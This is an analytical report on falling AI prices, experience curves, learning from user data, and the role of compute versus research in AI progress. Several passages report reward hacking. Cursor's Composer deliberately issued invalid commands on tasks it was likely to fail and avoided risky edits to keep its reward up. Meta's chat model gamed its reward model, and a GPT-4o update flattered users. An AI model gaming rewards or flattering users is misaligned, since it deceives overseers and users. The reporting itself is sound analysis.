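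| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress makes a given performance about three times cheaper each year. To adjust for hardware, they divided by 1.43. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 hardly changes the result, giving 3.1 for both benchmarks. The result depends much more on which models are included. When they included every open-weight model, even those that an earlier one had beaten, the hardware-adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which would mean no algorithmic progress. They argue that the main sample is more relevant because buyers normally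 choose the cheapest model that is good enough.

The threefold figure is a residual, so it includes every cause of falling prices other than better hardware. These causes include conventional research and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. They would also include any skill that hosting companies gain in running models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, notes that the cost of a token falls as a provider handles more requests at once and keeps its chips busier. If providers get better at this through practice, they are learning by doing, but the method of Gundlach and colleagues would count the improvement as algorithmic progress. The method also assumes that open-weight prices track costs. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) disputes this, arguing that providers with spare capacity have had to sell below marginal cost to win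 customers.

Prices also fall at very different rates at different levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year for the best-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold per year for the lowest-scoring group. A single learning rate for "AI" would average over these differences.

### Prices per token

Studies of list prices that adjust little or not at all for quality find slower declines. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, both faster than the two-year halving Du uses as the Moore's law benchmark. Flagship prices showed no usable trend.

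Time explains only 19% of the variation in the economy tier and 31% in the middle tier. Du also defined the tiers by price, so a model whose price drops below $0.50 per million tokens moves from the middle tier to the economy tier, and the largest price cuts partly disappear from the trend.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) bases its estimate on just two prices, so a single price change can substantially alter the result. It compares the $60 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in 2020 with the $1 it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, a 60-fold decline, or about twofold a year. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20, according to Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*, a post on an investor's blog. With the new price, the decline is 300-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

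*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to hold quality constant across the whole market. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability measure and matched it to 21,024 list prices to estimate quality-adjusted prices, as economists have long done for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

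That is far slower than a fivefold or tenfold fall, for several reasons. Zhu's index covers all models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level. It tracks the price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. It also includes the first seven months of 2026, when the index did not fall.

The result depends heavily on the benchmarks. Six of the ten that anchor the capability measure show signs that their questions were in some models' training data. Removing these six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated distances between them, which the price index depends on. Across Zhu's ways of handling this and other measurement errors, the estimated yearly fall in price ranges from 29% to 59%.

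### The cost of a finished task

The evidence on the price of a completed task conflicts. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concluded that this price had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. In the November revision, Zhu weakened this to a finding that the data do not establish a decline, because all twelve relevant confidence intervals include zero.

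Zhu's data could easily have missed a decline. Zhu took the number of tokens that each model uses per task from a single measurement in July or August 2026 and applied it to every earlier month. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models in a larger study by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of the cheapest way to complete a task, across models and settings, had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Epoch AI published the same figure in a September 2026 article, under a headline claiming that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

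How failed attempts are counted can affect cost estimates as much as the choice of data. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports the cost of running models on long computer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, cost an average of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it did not. Spreading the cost of the failures over the successes gives $838 per solved task, against $19 for the cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. By contrast, a newsletter, The Signal, describes a 246-task study by the company AlphaSense in which expensive American models finished complex work for less money than cheap Chinese ones because they needed fewer steps.

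### Fitting Wright's law to AI

There seems to be no published fit of Wright's law to the price of AI capability. The studies above measure how prices fall over time, so estimating a learning rate requires combining their results with the growth in use.

If the price of a capability falls tenfold a year and cumulative tokens grow tenfold, then m = g, b = 1, and the implied learning rate is 50%, above the usual range of 5% to 40%. However, the assumption about volume does much of the work here. Spending is price times quantity, so if spending grows at rate s while the price falls at rate m, the quantity grows at rate s + m. With steady growth this gives

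b = m / (s + m)

If the price of tokens falls tenfold while the number sold rises tenfold, customers spend the same amount every year, and the implied learning rate is exactly 50%. The rate is below 50% whenever total spending grows, however fast the price falls.

AI spending has been growing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index by the company Silicon Data, and that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. As rough annual rates, these figures mean a fourfold increase in spending and a 2.2-fold fall in price, so token use grows about 8.6 times a year. Combining that growth with each of the price trends gives very different learning rates:

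| Price | Yearly fall | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, quality held constant (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 15% |
| Per token, no quality adjustment (Fortune) | 2.2-fold | 22% |
| Fixed benchmark score, low estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold | 40% |
| Fixed benchmark score, high estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10-fold | 52% |
| Completed task (Emberson and Roodman) | 13-fold | 56% |

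The last two rates exceed 50% even though spending is growing, because price and quantity no longer refer to the same product. The price is for an old level of capability, while the quantity covers all tokens, including many from newer, more expensive models. A true experience curve for GPT-4's level of performance would count only the tokens sold at that level.

The growth in spending is also uncertain. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of corporate customers, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If total spending levelled off while token prices kept falling at the same rate, the learning rate in the second row would eventually rise from 22% to 50%, even though no one was cutting costs any faster.

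A calculation from the supply side has a similar problem. Let h be the rate at which computation gets cheaper, c the growth rate of computing power, and a the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that a constant share of chips serves users and that providers use every saved operation to produce more tokens of the same quality. The price of such a token then falls at rate a + h and the number of tokens grows at rate a + c, so

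b = (a + h) / (a + c)

With the chip figures (h = 0.40, c = 0.92) and threefold algorithmic progress (a = 1.10), b is 0.74 and the learning rate is 40%. Without algorithmic progress it would be 26%, the same as for chips. As algorithmic progress speeds up, the learning rate approaches 50%, because better algorithms add equally to the fall in price and the growth in volume. A laboratory could therefore raise the measured learning rate by publishing better algorithms, even if it had never served a user.

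### What could produce these rates

Research is only one explanation for a steep curve. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in cost, although Du's breakdown gives it almost no role. He assigns nearly all of the fall to a residual, which he interprets as better software and model designs. One such design is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. For example, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token.

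Competition can lower prices without any change in cost. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens and OpenAI released a much cheaper model that matched GPT-4. By his figures, OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% over three years. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du takes this gap as proof that OpenAI's price reflected market power and not cost. The gap doesn't prove that, since DeepSeek may have had lower costs or been selling at a loss, but some of the fall in price probably came from lower margins.

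By 2026 margins may have been rising. Tunguz writes that vendors were shifting from subsidies meant to win market share to prices meant to earn a profit. The Signal reports that in August DeepSeek raised the price of its V4-Pro model and began charging double at peak hours. A price increase like this would look like lost know-how on a curve fitted to prices, even if DeepSeek's costs were still falling.

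The product also changes. A model that matches GPT-4's score two years later is usually much smaller, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If a cheaper model matches the old one on a benchmark but handles unusual requests less well, part of the apparent saving comes from lower quality.

Falling prices can also increase use. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market for AI by more than tenfold, because applications such as bulk document processing become worth paying for. Demand this elastic would produce an apparent learning rate of just under 50% even if providers learned nothing from serving customers.

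All of these have grown together, so the fit cannot separate their effects. The prices of individual models offer a more direct test. If providers learn to run a model more cheaply by running it, its price should fall as use accumulates. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year, which at 8.6-fold growth in use corresponds to a learning rate of about 2%. Nearly all of the quality-adjusted decline came in months when new models appeared. Half of that decline occurred in February and September 2025, after releases that included DeepSeek's R1 and the smaller versions of GPT-5.

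This does not rule out learning by doing. Companies seldom change the list price of an existing model, so they may keep any savings as profit until they release a successor. When they do change a price, the change can be large, as with the 80% cut to Luna's price. What companies learn from operating one model may also help them design a cheaper successor, but they would need research to turn that experience into a new model and could not get the benefit simply by selling more of the old one.

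The first half of 2026 also fits poorly with a simple experience curve. Spending on language models doubled over roughly that period, yet Zhu's index did not fall between January and July. However, the estimate's interval allows a fall of up to 17%, and scarcity may have kept prices up while costs fell. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Data on providers' costs, unlike list prices, could show whether serving more users was still making each answer cheaper to produce.

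## Does serving users make the next model better?

Developers that retrain a model on real use report gains of about 2% to nearly 40% on measures of how users respond, such as how often programmers accept its suggestions. These figures seldom separate the effect of users' data from that of paid annotators, new features and better training methods. The clearest estimate of the effect of additional usage data comes from web search, where each doubling of the data brings a small improvement.

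### From use to training

Some users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Far more leave indirect evidence when they rephrase a question, ask for another answer, abandon the conversation, or accept code and then rewrite much of it. For an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps), the developer may also see whether the task succeeded.

Before training on these records, the developer removes private and unsafe material and selects a varied sample. It can then fine-tune the model, training it further to imitate the best answers. It can also train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people will like an answer, and use reinforcement learning (RL) to make high-scoring answers more likely. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version, measures whether the new one is better.

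Much of the raw data from serving users is never used for training. Many business customers refuse to let a developer train on their data, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that the winning sales pitch to companies is currently "we will never train on your data". Users also repeat popular requests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta discards messages that closely resemble others and limits any one chat character to 3% of the sample.

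The remaining data is noisy. Meta showed the same pairs of answers to three annotators and tested whether a reward model could predict which answer they preferred. Training raised the model's accuracy from 59% to at most 60% when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's opinion, but from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed.

Outside researchers can check little of this. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), few open datasets of real conversations exist because the field lacked an effective method for learning from them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found clear improvements from training on users' conversations and written feedback, but it used a fixed dataset. The evidence on continuous retraining comes mostly from companies writing about their own products.

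### Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a loop. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions from the company's Llama 3.1 model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

After the launch, Meta tested each new version on about 10% of traffic for a week. Seven of the eight versions raised both breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them when they did). The largest gains over the version then in use were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

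User data does not explain all of this improvement. Letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in one test, and changing the RL method raised it by 1.5% in another. The model also improved before it had any public users. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7, the last one before launch, and then to 5.8% in version 8. Even after launch, users mostly supplied realistic conversations, while trained, paid annotators supplied the main reward signal and most of the judgements about which answers were good.

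One experiment isolates part of the value of serving users. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on messages from the latest version's traffic and the other on messages from earlier versions. The first copy achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Recent conversations were thus more useful for training than old ones, whereas an ordinary experience curve gives every past unit equal weight.

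The reward models aged in a similar way. This table shows how often two of them correctly predicted annotators' preferences in four batches of data from late 2024. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

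The September model did much worse on data only a month newer. Adding later batches fixed this but barely improved accuracy on the September data. Meta therefore had to keep collecting data as its users and product changed, and only part of that effort produced lasting knowledge.

Optimizing harder on the same data did not help either. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons against its predecessor when scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%. But breadth barely rose, and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to raise its reward score in ways that did not please people. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, which limits how far they optimize in each round before collecting new data.

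Engagement is also a narrow measure of quality. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, while the Llama model of the same size scored 68.0%. Training for lively conversation may improve a chat product without making the model more capable.

### Code completion and coding agents

Programming tools provide clearer signals, because a programmer usually wants working code and either keeps it or doesn't. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

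Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximizes this reward makes a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

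The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply almost no change in the number of accepted suggestions, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79. Programmers would see about 21 fewer bad suggestions, which is a real benefit, but the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

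Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to raise its reward without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

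*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, used at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished working there, it extracts the code that is now between those two pieces of text. A larger model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the smaller model learns to produce it. A rejected suggestion therefore provides a correct answer as well as a negative rating.

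The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. As happened with Tab, an acceptance rate can rise without users accepting more code, so this figure alone does not show how much more useful the model became. Dong and colleagues also report that the gains carried over to programmers outside the company and kept growing with more data. The carryover matters more for the next model, because it suggests that the model learned something general about programming and not just one company's habits. The continued growth is compatible with diminishing returns, since gains can keep growing while each extra example adds less.

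### When ratings reward flattery

Frontier developers have published few comparable measurements. The best-documented case is OpenAI's failed update of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24–25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

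The A/B test failed to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model based on the user data.

Meta's results suggest why ratings can mislead. Its users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. They seldom rewarded a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. Nie and colleagues judged models of these signals unsuitable as direct targets for RL and used them only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning.

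A developer with more users would collect more user ratings, but extra ratings do not remove a bias that most of them share. They can make the problem worse by making the developer more confident in the wrong target. Improving a model through use therefore depends on another standard of quality, such as expert judgement or whether code passes its tests.

### What more data is worth

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have, and competition authorities have asked whether Google's lead comes from its data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates what Google's search and click data would be worth to Microsoft's Bing.

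They took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year, measuring how often users clicked the top result. Clicks can change for other reasons, for example because a news story gets old. To exclude these, they counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different result on top. They then fitted this curve to the click rate r after n searches for a term:

r(n) = α + β · (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

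When θ is 0, every extra search raises the click rate by the same amount. As θ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, so each doubling of searches adds the same amount. The estimates were 0.95 for θ and 0.0056 for β. With these values, going from 1,000 to 2,000 searches for a term raises its click rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and the next gain of similar size takes another 2,000 searches.

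On these estimates, access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. The gain is modest even though Google is far larger, because it depends on how many times Bing's data would have to double to match Google's. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. It rests on strong assumptions, and the curve comes only from new search terms. Language models may also transfer what they learn from one request to another more readily than search engines do, although Allcott and colleagues found similar results when they allowed for such transfer between search terms.

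The researchers also tested whether better results would attract users. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, they paid some participants to use Bing and showed some of these people its results in reverse order. Bing's share among those who saw the reversed results fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero. In a simulation that combined both estimates, giving Bing the data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%.

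### Better models, cheaper service and lock-in

If data explains little of Google's lead, habit and reputation must explain more of it. In one experiment, a third of the Google users who were paid $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks chose to keep it afterward. Another group was paid $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 46% of those who switched were still using it two months later. Of those who stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered. In the researchers' model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

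An AI developer could keep its customers for similar reasons. If a chatbot remembers a user's projects and preferences, the user loses more by leaving, even if the model is no better than a rival's. A large base of loyal users is therefore weak evidence that the developer has learned much from them.

Serving users also teaches a developer how to run its service. It can learn to process more requests together on the same chips (batching), reuse stored intermediate results for recurring text (caching), and prevent outages. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, which announces a new model for its coding assistant Copilot, reports that users accepted 12% more of the suggestions and that the system produced tokens three times as fast. Only the higher acceptance rate indicates better suggestions. The speed gain improves the service's response time or cost, and it could come from a smaller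 model or better software as easily as from experience serving users.

One way to tell these benefits apart is to look at what a new customer with no history receives. A better model gives that customer better answers from the first day, better operations provide the same answers faster or at lower cost, and lock-in provides no benefit. Operational savings can still help the next model indirectly by freeing chips or money for training. However, the savings from batching depend partly on current traffic, so a provider could lose some of them if its traffic fell, regardless of how much experience it had.

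### Will real-world data limit progress?

The value of usage data also depends on whether developers can do without it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on how language models gained their abilities, argues that models do well where good data exists and badly where it doesn't. They became good at programming because the public record includes failed attempts, corrections and discussions as well as finished code. Science has no equivalent record, because papers report results but seldom the failed experiments and the reasoning between them. On this view, a developer whose agents work alongside scientists could record the failures and reasoning that papers usually leave out.

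Forethought, a research organization, accepts that today's models need far more examples than people do, but expects this to change. It argues that a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve AI software without needing many more chips, would produce a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a human does. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, such an algorithm would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

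Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on simulated tasks can still work on real ones, because learning algorithms transfer well between tasks even though trained models transfer poorly. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, for example, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program, was used to train networks that mastered each game. Forethought expects data shortages to slow the intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating.

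Cursor's experience supports the opposite view, at least for current methods. Jackson and colleagues write that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, who may change the goal halfway or reject code that passes every test. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then use tricks to raise its reward. Training on real use avoids both problems, but it does not prevent cheating, as Composer's invalid commands show.

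Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. These judgements should be more informative, but each user will provide fewer of them. Cursor already needs large batches of data to distinguish progress from noise, so a developer with few users might wait a long time for enough feedback on long tasks.

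Developers are also finding substitutes for users. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade the edits its own model suggests, so it can train on unlabelled code. Developers can't learn what users will want next from either method, but both reduce the number of users they need.

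The two sides disagree mainly about how long present methods will last. Forethought concedes that the need for data may significantly delay the automation of AI research, the step on which the rest of its forecast depends. But a developer can collect much of the data for that step from its own researchers, without serving any customers. And if an algorithm as efficient as Forethought expects arrives, years of accumulated user interactions would give a developer much less of a lead, because a rival could use a few months of recordings to train a model for the same jobs.

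## Does accumulated experience matter more than the pace of research?

If usage data improves the next model only a little, a leading developer's advantage must come mostly from something else. The main candidates are research and the computation used for training and experiments. The evidence favors both over deployment as explanations. It also suggests that much of what looks like accumulated experience comes from running known methods on more hardware. Now that AI systems do research, the effects of research and computation are harder to separate.

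### What a newcomer would reveal

Research staff, computation and use have all grown exponentially, so by Sahal's identity AI progress will fit a smooth curve against any of them. A newcomer with plenty of money but no accumulated experience provides a better test than these fits, because money buys some of these things faster than others.

| Progress follows | What the newcomer can buy | Prediction |
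|---|---|---|
| Calendar time and research effort | Researchers, who bring what the field already knows | It starts near the frontier and then moves as fast as its research does |
| Cumulative computation | Chips | It closes the gap as fast as it can run experiments and train models |
| Deployment | Users, through low prices or advertising | Its models stay behind until it has served many people |

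The prediction for computation is weaker than it looks, because early experience quickly becomes a small share of the total in a fast-growing field. Suppose the leader's use of computation grows fivefold a year. The latest year then accounts for 80% of all the computation it has used. A newcomer that matches the leader's use for that year has 80% of the leader's experience, and with a learning rate of 20% its costs are only 7% higher. The same arithmetic applies to deployment, but a newcomer can't rent a year's worth of users the way it can rent chips.

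### Most innovations gave small gains

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of computation to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 25, the gain is fourfold.

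Their first experiments were ablations, which remove one component from a system to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern parts one at a time with older ones. They measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most of the modern parts reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. If the separate gains simply multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before it. The measured figure was 7.9, so the gains partly overlap.

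A second set of experiments tested whether the gains depend on scale. The team trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to the best results at each level of computation C:

loss = 1.9 + k · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The slope, α, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gains more from each increase in computation. Its advantage widened from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments. A Transformer with 2017-style parts had an α of 0.089, so the improvements since then hardly changed the slope.

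One other innovation that depended on scale was a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting too much into model size, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this. The difference between the two recipes is small for modest training runs and grows for very large ones.

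Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the total gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold. The early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the progress came from the first two, which depend on scale. The computation behind notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparently steady stream of discoveries may largely reflect steady growth in computation.

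The argument also undermines the idea that algorithmic progress has a single rate. If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer on more and more computation, their efficiency grows exponentially relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an earlier Transformer of the same kind.

The exact numbers are unreliable because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that a few innovations account for most of the gain is more reliable, because it held under these changes in the slopes.

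### An experience curve without learning

The fitted slopes imply something that looks very much like Wright's law. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's advantage f grows with the computation C that the LSTM uses:

f ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each doubling of C multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 1.21, so the computation it needs relative to the LSTM falls by 18%. If training runs grow at a constant rate, the industry's cumulative computation is a fixed multiple of the latest run. Plotting efficiency against cumulative computation therefore gives the same 18% per doubling, which is an ordinary learning rate for an experience curve.

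This curve can arise without anyone learning anything, so the effect is closer to an economy of scale than to learning by doing. A developer gets no benefit from repeating a training run a hundred times at the same size, but a newcomer that trains the published Transformer once at the leader's scale gets the full benefit.

Developers can also learn from large runs, though. The Kaplan recipe lasted two years partly because its flaws show up clearly only in large, expensive experiments. According to an Epoch AI newsletter essay, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Knowing which ideas fail is a form of experience, and developers need computation to gain it.

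Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out how much the measured pace of research depends on the size of the training run. It uses earlier estimates from Gundlach's team that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for the largest runs, but only 155-fold for a run fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months for the largest runs and every 13 months for the fixed-size run. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so progress at fixed computation has been much slower since then.

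Forethought suspects that scale plays an even larger role. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant twofold gain, but two other studies put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for large runs and found that it keeps growing. Scale may also make discoveries easier. With today's computing power, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. If so, a newcomer with enough chips would need less accumulated judgement to see which methods work.

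Forethought acknowledges that this reading is limited because the measurements cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent gain comes from later stages, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, which Epoch AI's essay cites, suggests that some of these gains also depend on scale, because improved reinforcement learning methods changed the slope of the training curves. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with scale, but it calls the question deeply uncertain and knows of no work that clearly shows how large they are at each level of computation.

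Better data is a rival explanation for fast progress. Epoch AI's essay points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which scale alone can't explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, gives an example. Nanochat, a small open project, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 in training costs, against about $43,000 for the original. That is a 600-fold drop, and the post suggests how it might break down:

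| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The factors are guesses by a self-described non-expert. But if data matters this much, research effort counts for more than Gundlach's experiments suggest, since people had to select and write that data. Newcomers also don't have to repeat that experience. Nanochat itself trains on a curated public dataset.

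### Where developers spend their computation

Developers know better than outsiders what improves their models, and outsiders can infer some of this from how developers spend their money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending.

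| Developer | R&D computation | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. According to Epoch AI, experiments took most of OpenAI's total computing budget in 2024, and so more than serving users did. The Chinese figures are rough. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model's training runs, and the share falls to about 12% without them.

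These figures are evidence against a version of the computation hypothesis in which only the size of the final training run matters. GPT-5 is also evidence against it, because its final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably still took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

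Spending on experiments is also hard to assign to one hypothesis. An experiment uses computation, but researchers choose it, and it produces knowledge. The problem with the two-factor curve recurs here, because developers that buy more chips for experiments usually hire more researchers to use them.

Economists sometimes separate the two inputs by their shares of spending. If a company minimizes its costs, the share of its budget that goes to an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied this rule to American research organizations, where pay makes up about 80% of value added. Their model of AI progress is

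Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where Y is research output, K is computing capacity, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant that covers everything else. Ten times the computation raises output 1.6-fold, while ten times the researchers raises it 6.3-fold. The model helps explain why computing capacity doubled every two years while AI papers and patents doubled only every ten.

It fits frontier developers less well. Scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers did. Research staff made up less than half of development costs for the models for which Cottier and colleagues had full estimates. By the same rule, computation matters about as much as people at these companies, or more.

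### Newcomers near the frontier

DeepSeek is the best-known newcomer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, and within months DeepSeek released a close competitor, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculatively puts o1 at ten times that. DeepSeek had served far fewer people than OpenAI and had far less computation, so its success is hard to reconcile with either a strong deployment effect or a strict computation hypothesis. Its skilled researchers had invented efficient methods of their own, and it could learn from what the leaders had already done.

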